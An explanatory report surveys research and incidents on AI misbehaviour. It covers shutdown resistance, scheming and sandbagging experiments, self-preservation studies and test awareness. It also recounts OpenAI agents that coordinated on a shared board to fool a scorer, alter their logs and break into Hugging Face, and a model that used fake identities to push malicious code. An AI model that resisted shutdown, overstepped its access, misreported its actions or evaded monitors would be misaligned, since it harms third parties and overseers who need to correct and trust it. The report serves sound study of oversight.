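Palisade Research, an American non-profit, gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models received a warning that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. *The Law of Stop* reports more than 100,000 trials in total. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. Shutdown would have kept them from finishing the maths problems, but nothing in the basic version of the experiment suggested that they would be permanently deleted.

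Resistance to shutdown depended heavily on the instructions in the prompt. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A clearer instruction to allow shutdown even if it interfered with the task left Grok 4 at 67%. Only an instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else brought it down to 2%. The position of the instruction within the prompt also mattered, which may be why *The Law of Stop* cites rates of up to 97% for some models explicitly instructed to allow shutdown.

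Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. They built a similar test and read the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often treated the shutdown notice as an obstacle to its assigned task and sometimes as part of the puzzle. They then rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took priority and to explain how to comply. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs each. Compliance stayed at 100% when the prompt added that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one.

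The most telling control kept the original wording but moved the shutdown request to after the models had finished the maths. All three models complied every time. A model that valued its own survival would have had as much reason to resist shutdown after finishing the maths as before.

Palisade and its critics disagree less than the publicity implies. Palisade also attributes the resistance to the task in the title of the published version of its study, *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*. It found that telling a model it would never run again raised resistance only modestly, and only in models that already resisted. Palisade and the DeepMind team did get different results when they gave models clearer instructions, probably because the two teams worded the instructions differently.

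How reassuring this is remains in dispute. The DeepMind team interprets the danger as an accident caused by ambiguous instructions, which developers can fix by writing better ones. The other interpretation is that the models did what the theory of instrumental goals predicts, avoiding shutdown because it would have stopped their task, until an instruction outweighed that reason. If so, developers can add a sentence about shutdown, but they can't list in advance every other unwanted step that might help with a task. The experiments fit both interpretations. Either way, an off switch isn't dependable if the operator has to find the right wording before it works.

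Thorstad gives several reasons not to infer that future systems would resist shutdown during a catastrophe. The experiment used a single maths task that involved no significant harm, and when instructions were clear, resistance came mainly from one model out of 13. He reads most results for the other 12 as possible evidence against widespread resistance. That reading is fair for models given clear instructions, but without such instructions, o3 and GPT-5 also resisted in most runs.

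### Scheming and training against it

Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published its best-known experiments in December 2024. They covered models that are now several generations old, including OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In one scenario described by Summerfield and colleagues, Apollo prompted a model to pursue a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and told it that nothing else mattered. The model then read that its developers wanted something different, and it had a chance to disable an oversight mechanism, which some models did. In another scenario, a model scored lower after learning that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of a set of questions correctly.

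Apollo showed that these models could scheme for a goal they had been given, but not that they would do so in ordinary use. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) classes the scenarios as strongly nudged and as evidence of what models can do. The prompt told the models to pursue their goal at all costs, and they gained nothing for themselves except the chance to do that.

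In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI reported an attempt to train o3 and o4-mini not to act covertly. They taught the models written principles against covert action and trained them to reason about those principles before acting. Across 26 kinds of test that the training had not covered, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, though a few serious failures remained. References to being tested also became more common in the trained models' outputs, and the researchers found that awareness of being tested itself made covert action less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this awareness.

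In a later, more realistic experiment at Google DeepMind, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues gave Gemini models coding tasks in the company's real alignment research code, with opportunities to pursue instrumental goals. The models did not scheme unprompted, but they sometimes schemed or attempted sabotage when prompts gave them a hidden goal or encouraged them to be more goal-directed. Companies that sell agents have commercial reasons to encourage persistence and initiative, so the models' behavior under these prompts may be relevant to ordinary use.

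### The comparison with ape-language research

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach human language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and many researchers believed that she had invented a phrase. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. Nim's longest sequence was a 16-sign plea for an orange, and Terrace found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim's signs.

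Some reported examples of AI misbehaviour deserve criticism. One of the most repeated stories about AI deception is that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that he would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website, because the model couldn't browse the web. They also criticise a study of cheating at chess for counting some unexpected moves as attempts to hack the game, when the model may simply have played badly.

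Their main complaint is that the experiments lack controls. If a prompt tells a model to answer as many questions as possible and also to shut down, the model may waver between the two instructions. They suggest testing whether it would waver in the same way between two desserts when the prompt recommends one and praises the other. If it would, the result is frightening only because the scenario involves shutdown. They also question words like "pretending", which one study of a Claude model used 137 times, because the model may be playing a role, and an actor's convincing performance as a gangster tells the audience little about how he behaves at home.

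Defenders of the research reply that a single example is enough to reveal a severe danger, and that waiting for perfect controls is unwise when models improve every few months. Summerfield and colleagues grant that speed sometimes justifies early publication, but maintain that one example can't distinguish a habit from a fluke. Both points seem right. One dramatic transcript is a good reason to run more tests, but it gives legislators little basis for saying how often models behave that way.

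They are less persuasive when they suggest that scheming is much less worrying if it is only a form of following instructions, though they accept that it could still do harm. A company could, without malice, give its agent much the same prompt as Apollo did by telling it to hit a target whatever happens.

Some of the complaints are also out of date. In July 2025 the critics could find no formal peer review of any of the primary studies they had cited as evidence of scheming. Palisade's study has since appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. More importantly, newer experiments include the kind of controls the critics asked for.

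### Newer tests with ordinary work and better controls

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave AI agents deliberately dull tasks, such as auditing a ledger, submitting a computing job or keeping a cloud service within budget. Each task had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as moving credits from another team without the finance department's approval or tampering with shutdown controls. They tested ten models on seven tasks, each in eight versions, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

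Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The rules allowed the shortcut in two of the eight versions, so not all 86 runs broke them. Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the number of runs with the shortcut from 4 in 210 to 37 in 210. Stressing that success was critical made no difference.

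In one case, an agent running on the model GLM-5.1 was still 500 credits short after trying the permitted ways to save money, so it took the credits from another team. It wrote that finance would sort out the transfer later. In the same position, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. The first agent's action was power-seeking because it acquired resources beyond its authority, but it did so for the task and disclosed what it had done. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users.

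Zhang and colleagues found much higher rates when agents had to make decisions about themselves. In each of their 142 scenarios, a simulated person asks an agent to, for example, accept shutdown, report its own fault or hand its work to a replacement. They counted self-preservation when the agent tried to prevent, delay or reverse such a change, whatever its reason. It appeared in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes across 15 models. Rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude Opus 5.5 also had one of the lowest rates. Agents resisted most often, 69% of the time, when asked to give up access or computing power.

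Most scenarios combined several pressures, such as permanent deletion and little chance of review, so the average is not a forecast for everyday use. The count also includes milder behaviour than the word "self-preservation" suggests. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61%, but in 43% of its cases it handed the decision back to the human. Many managers would prefer this, and Zhang and colleagues accept that deferring can be reasonable, but they treated it as delay because the human had already delegated the decision.

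The comparisons between matched scenarios are more informative than the averages:

| What the agent had to do | Version | Self-preservation or sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Take a short knowledge test | A high score leads to its replacement and deletion | 24% answered wrongly on purpose |
| | The score has no such consequence | 5% |
| Uninstall itself and delete its memory | Ordinary memory | 10% |
| | The memory holds a free clinic's only copy of its notes | 54% |
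| Carry out a cost cut | The cut removes the agent | 51% |
| | The cut removes an ordinary tool | 64% |

The knowledge test is some of the best evidence that agents sometimes act to protect themselves, because it changed only the consequence for the agent. The clinic's notes suggest concern for other people's interests. In the cost cut, agents defended an ordinary tool at least as often as they defended themselves, which is a reason for caution when counting cases of "self-preservation".

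When agents resisted, they most often cited what would happen to them (37% of cases), followed by the task (30%) and other people (19%). A model's stated reason may not be its real one, but different changes to the experiment affected different reasons. When the agent faced restriction instead of deletion, mentions of its own fate fell from 10% to 3% of all episodes, while mentions of the task stayed at 12%. Giving the agent less freedom over how it worked roughly halved mentions of the task but did not change mentions of the other reasons, so no single remedy is likely to address both an agent's concern for its own fate and its concern for the task.

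The agents' statements also often failed to match their actions. In 35% of self-preservation cases, the agent promised to take the requested step but never did. In another 9%, it claimed to have taken a step that it had not. An inspector who read only the conversation would have passed many of these agents, so a law requiring records of agents' actions would be more useful than one requiring transcripts.

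### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use, or it may play along with the fictional scenario. In one part of Anthropic's blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. One might have expected the opposite if the model had merely been playing along. However, this was not a controlled comparison, because the runs were grouped by the model's own statements. Whatever led it to call a situation real may also have made blackmail more likely.

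The pattern doesn't hold in every experiment. Zhang and colleagues saved the written reasoning of three models. Two of the models called almost every episode a test but still showed self-preservation. Telling agents that they were being evaluated lowered the rate only from 68% to 60%. In the office tasks, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of test awareness in 11 of the 1,680 transcripts, and one of those agents took the shortcut even though it suspected the exercise was designed to catch it misbehaving.

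Such searches find only the suspicions that a model writes down. Bengio and colleagues warn that models are also increasingly exploiting loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. An agent that sabotages its work in a test has shown that it is capable of sabotage. Good behavior is harder to interpret, because the agent may be safe, may have recognized the test, or may never have faced a situation that would lead it to misbehave.

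## Incidents in which AI agents attacked real systems

In July 2026, AI agents attacked real companies and people without being asked to, during cybersecurity tests at OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute. Nobody had scripted these attacks, whereas critics of the laboratory experiments could say that researchers had written a story in which blackmail was the natural next step. The cause of the attacks is still in dispute.

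OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the break-in. Three outside researchers examined the agents' messages and written reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

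### A test with impossible tasks

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In the test, each agent receives software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". The agents worked in sandboxes, sealed-off computer environments with no direct internet access. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking by customers.

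Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the specified flaw gave no way to reach the flag. ExploitGym's developers estimate that this affects 30–40% of the target programs. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public with its filters on.

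OpenAI had already received several warnings. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it couldn't reach. It tried to break into Artifactory, a store of software packages that the agents shared. Four days later another agent left a note in the store asking for a file it needed, and others soon began leaving notes too. On 26 June agents in an earlier ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. The staff on call traced the activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it.

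On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the store. OpenAI replaced it, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI now accepts that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

### The message board

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task noticed that it could create folders in shared storage and that other agents could read their names. It created a folder whose name was a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board.

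The agents quickly worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without doing the task, and submitting it would have earned them full marks. But they had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not put such a check in place, but hundreds of the agents spent the next few days trying to deceive it.

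The agents organised this work with some skill. One agent with a large remaining computing budget sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. They agreed on ways to pause or veto each other's actions. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, they began signing important messages cryptographically.

Agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. All the alterations they found were small, easily spotted trials, but they could have missed subtler ones. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts unless those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators.

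### The attack and its end

The attack on Hugging Face began with the effort to fool the scorer. Agents thought the company's site might hold records of earlier test runs, which could show how the scoring worked. On 10 July, one agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board.

Early the next morning, the same agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers disclose private files. Another agent used the same method and shared it. Over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined in, and about 700 took part in total.

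That afternoon an agent managed to run its own commands on the company's servers. According to OpenAI, the agents went from one compromised machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They ran code on 41 of the dataset-processing servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

At about 01:30 on 12 July many of the agents, including the main organisers of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an external process killed them, but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI, a customer, then asked Hugging Face whether its own data had been affected. On 19 July an alarm about activity inside OpenAI's systems led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it found evidence that its own agents were the intruders.

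### Whether the agents were seeking power

The agents were power-seeking in the sense that they acquired access nobody had authorised. They took credentials, gained control of other people's machines and created administrator accounts for themselves. OpenAI's staff later removed 22 of these accounts. The agents did this on purpose and often acknowledged in their reasoning that it was out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another accepted that the attack was outside the intended scope but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

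A few agents held back. One refused to take part after recognising the activity as malicious. Another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and a third vetoed the email because it might amount to manipulating a real person. These agents could evidently recognise a limit and enforce it on each other, but they rarely did so with the break-in. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them alerted anyone.

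To find out why agents joined, Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason found in the agent's transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To gain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
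| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To reset the program it was meant to hack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail, so small differences between the rows mean little. About 60 of the agents seemed to focus mainly on the scorer, and about 30 mainly on solutions or other agents' work. OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. On either account, the agents sought access to pass a test, and nothing in the published evidence shows a further aim.

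This behavior fits the theory of instrumental goals better than the popular picture of a machine that wants to rule or survive. Some agents volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own attempts, because the results would help others. One coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Agents that had already seen a calculated flag thought the scorer would fail them whatever they did, so they had little reason of their own to keep running.

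The theory does less to explain why agents did so much for others when it didn't help with their own tasks. Training may explain it better. OpenAI had rewarded its models for working together through an official tool, and it believes the habit spread to channels it had not approved.

Training had also rewarded agents for taking access they had not been given. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no setting for the time. The agent found a way to take full control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. The power-seeking in July therefore seems to be at least partly a learned way of dealing with broken tasks.

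An agent's access could also remain usable after the agent stopped running. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found a signing key and other material that earlier agents had left in the store, and used it to make themselves administrators again. This did not require any agent to have a long-term plan, only to leave something useful behind.

### Two readings of the attack

Cotra personally regards the attack as a major warning. Publicly known cases of cheating from six months earlier involved single agents changing a test or looking up an answer. In this attack, more than a thousand agents worked together for days on ways to undermine the scoring and cover their tracks. She wrote that, compared with those earlier cases, it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

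Cotra thinks that by early 2027, frontier agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of agents running inside an AI company without permission. If they did, they could weaken the systems meant to find them and bring newer, more capable models into the group. As the company handed more of its work to these models, the group might come to control the development of future AI, at a time when governments and armed forces might depend on AI. The July agents made little effort to hide from people, but she thinks they could easily have hidden if they had wanted to fool human investigators.

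OpenAI gives a less alarming explanation. It calls the attack misaligned behaviour in "an outlier scenario", caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. On this view, the attack was a known problem, reward hacking, on a new scale. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents' tendency to compromise outside systems fell to less than 1% of its earlier level when they ran with the software and instructions used in Codex, the company's commercial coding agent. A second model, which Codex can use to review risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

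Those results are reassuring for customers who use the safeguards, but the research agents that carried out the attack ran without them. OpenAI's chronology also suggests the combination was less rare than "outlier" implies. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and had gained unauthorised internet access that month and administrator access in June.

Cotra's "halfway" is a rough estimate and may understate the remaining distance to a takeover. The July agents had shown that they could organise, hack and persist, but they hadn't shown any wish to keep power after the test ended, and a takeover would require something like that. Whether more capable models will acquire longer-term aims depends on how companies train them, which the investigation did not cover. Signs that agents were hiding from people, rather than from software, would support Cotra's view. Wijk and colleagues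 found frequent reasoning about evading automated security checks, but only rare and weak reasoning about evading humans.

### Limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine. Their agreement with the company covered seven questions, but not how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse or whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they state that they disclosed any removal important to their conclusions.

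The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, because most transcripts were far too long for people to read in the time available. They gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. The investigators saw no sign that the agents had lied to them but could not rule it out.

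The investigators also had no access to the internal model behind most of the attack, so they could not change one detail and see whether it behaved differently, as researchers can in a laboratory. They had to rely on what the agents had written at the time, which makes their account of motives much less reliable than their figures for the size of the board. Those figures are fairly reliable because the investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that their transcripts covered well over 95% of the board's activity.

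### An attack on a real software project

On 28 July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute had given agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* records 122 runs with seven models, all with the developers' hacking filters switched off. AISI counted 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

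In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It researched the people who maintained the project, invented several identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alarm and has found no real-world harm from the incident.

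AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not have to break out of anything. It also had not told them to avoid real people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the agent behaved the same way in other runs where it had what it needed.

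The choice of model also seems to have mattered. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, while the other five models never did so in their combined 44 runs. The numbers are small, and the mistake in the instructions may not have affected every model equally.

AISI stresses that companies do not normally offer models in this configuration. This is only partly reassuring for Mythos 5. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic supplies the model to invited organisations for defensive security work without the safety filters built into Fable 5, its public counterpart.

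### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as "personas", or characters in the exercise. If it believed this, the attack was a dangerous factual mistake, and better information should have stopped it. In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for AISI (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

The researchers returned the model to the moment before it submitted the malicious code, this time with a simulated internet. Agents on long tasks work from a summary of their work so far. To this summary, the researchers added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the agent was on the real internet. They let the model continue and, separately, asked it whether the attack would harm a real person.

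Once the researchers had added about four facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16. Those facts should have made an explicit prohibition unnecessary. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. Grok 4 had likewise not always obeyed an explicit instruction to allow its own shutdown.

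Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined how Mythos 5 had concluded that its targets were simulated. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, but a human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was not real, and they call this "motivated reasoning".

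The experiment is flawed because the maintainer in the replay really was simulated. A model that recognised this might attack even if it were unwilling to harm anyone. The researchers left one newer model, GPT-6 Astra, out of the comparison because it recognised simulations too often. Mythos 5's answers are evidence against this explanation, since they stated that a real person would be hurt. But a model may treat a hacking task as a game even if it treats a direct question as a test of its values.

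Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better in the follow-up tests, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Possible explanations are better training and greater awareness of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues think this awareness may account for part of the improvement in Claude Opus 5.5, the only model in their comparison that did not attack.

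Motivated reasoning also makes an agent harder to supervise, because a supervisor who reads the reasoning may accept the same bad excuse as the agent. Anthropic had earlier examined four incidents in which Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, when a mistake had connected them to the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct in that investigation, because the model's reasoning seemed to justify it.

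### How the two cases compare

In both cases, persistent agents worked on difficult and sometimes impossible hacking tasks with their filters off, and they treated real systems and people as a means of finishing. Neither case shows how often agents would do this in ordinary office work, because these agents had been assigned to hack and only had to decide where to stop.

Many of OpenAI's agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds and continued anyway, while Mythos 5 argued that its targets were not real. These failures may need different remedies, because better information about where a test ends might help an agent that is honestly confused but would do little for one that knows its attack is out of bounds.

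The number of agents matters too. At AISI, one agent left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents reused accounts it had set up, but most of the activity came from a single run. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, and the message board let each discovery spread to hundreds of them. Safety-testing one agent at a time would not have shown how discoveries spread between agents.

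AISI responded faster, but it also noticed the activity late. The activity began on 25 July, three days before the alarm, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. The malicious code failed because a volunteer or employee outside the institute read it carefully and rejected it. Both attacks came from models being tested, some of which their developers never meant to release, so a law that applied only once a company put a model on sale would not have covered much of the activity.

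## Superhuman abilities and the limits of human oversight

The maintainer who rejected Mythos 5's malicious code had to read it and recognise that something was wrong. Most human oversight of AI depends on a person looking at what the system did and judging it. That gets harder when the work is too advanced for the reviewer or arrives faster than anyone can read it. Both now happen in parts of mathematics, cybersecurity and AI research.

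### A proof ahead of its readers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results from an unreleased internal model. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximation. Some problems, such as splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them, are too hard to solve exactly at any useful size, so engineers settle for good approximate answers. For the network problem, a method from the 1990s guarantees about 88% of the maximum number of links. The conjecture implies that doing even slightly better is NP-hard, here and for many similar problems, so nobody should expect to find a fast method that does it.

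Almost no human had understood any of the new proofs when OpenAI released them, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Aaronson recounts that his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her, texted him, "It feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics." Human researchers had been making progress too. Three computer scientists who had heard rumours of the AI proof rushed to publish a milestone result of their own, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026).

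OpenAI also published a version of the proof that a computer can check line by line, so mathematicians could know the proof was correct before they understood it. Few other kinds of work have a check like this.

### Breaking into a defended network

The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI and the security firm SpecterOps then spent five months on a harder range called Zero Energy, as Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Its design follows many practices that experts recommend to real companies. Earlier ranges had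 a weak path for models to find, but AISI planted none in Zero Energy.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to last much longer.

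AISI had switched off the models' hacking safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company's network, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out.

An active defence might matter a great deal. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate set of hacking tests, the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. It scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 52% on evasion, against 51% for the older model. To keep power it had taken, a system would need to be good at both network attacks and evasion.

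### What a time horizon measures

METR, the evaluation group that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, tracks AI progress with a measure called the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a skilled human would need, not the time the AI spends, which may be only a few minutes.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure. They timed skilled people on software and research tasks and had AI agents attempt the same ones. The 170 tasks took people anywhere from about a second to about 30 hours. One of the shorter ones was picking out a script from four file names (3 seconds), and one of the longer ones was making a trading program run 30 times faster (8 hours). For each model, they then fitted a curve of this form:

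p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

- p is the probability that the model completes a task.
- t is the time a skilled human needs for it.
- h is the model's time horizon.
- β (beta) sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

When a task is as long as the model's horizon, t/h is 1 and p is 1/2, so the model succeeds half the time. Someone who needs reliable work would want a higher success rate, and Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. If that ratio still holds, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours completes tasks of about five hours 80% of the time.

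The best models had a time horizon of about 50 minutes in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026 on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled humans who had tried the same tasks.

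Models did much worse at work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Training by reward works best where software can check the answer, which may explain the gap. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming. Progress had not sped up on the fourth, which gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

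### A year of doubling

If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows roughly tenfold in a year, so 27 hours would become about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

At the current pace, models would reach a time horizon of one working month (167 hours) around September 2027. This date is an extrapolation, which assumes that the trend will continue. A forecast would have to judge how likely that is, considering factors such as the supply of chips, the money to buy them and new training methods. The trend has already changed. Kwa and colleagues measured a doubling time of seven months and extrapolated that models would reach the same horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. That now looks too slow, but the 2027 date could as easily be too early.

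The measurement is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however the calculation treated the human timings. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error in those timings could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, that amounts to only about four months of progress.

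Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking humans 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Extending AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Today's horizons are well past 30 minutes, so the finding matters more for interpreting past progress than for estimating its current speed.

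A more serious objection is that the tasks are too tidy. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research work. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam calculated these estimates from a broader index of AI test scores, so they are not METR's own measurements, and he had no comparable data from Anthropic.

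Part of the gap may depend on which humans the models are compared with. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own programmers to fix problems in METR's code. A model that can do a job that takes a newcomer eight hours may therefore be able to do only jobs that take an experienced employee an hour or so. They also found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. Naam's evidence is a good reason to doubt that the 27-hour figure describes office work. Whether his evidence refutes the trend is less clear, although he argues that OpenAI's internal horizon has also grown much more slowly than predicted. A law that limited how fast AI abilities may grow would have to specify which of these measures to use.

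### When the work outruns the reviewer

AI systems become harder to control as their abilities exceed those of their reviewers, because a reviewer who can't follow the work can only judge whether it looks right. Training on those judgements rewards convincing work, even when it is wrong. An expert can sometimes catch a subtle flaw by comparing the work with how they would have done it, but this stops helping once the system uses a method no expert would have thought of.

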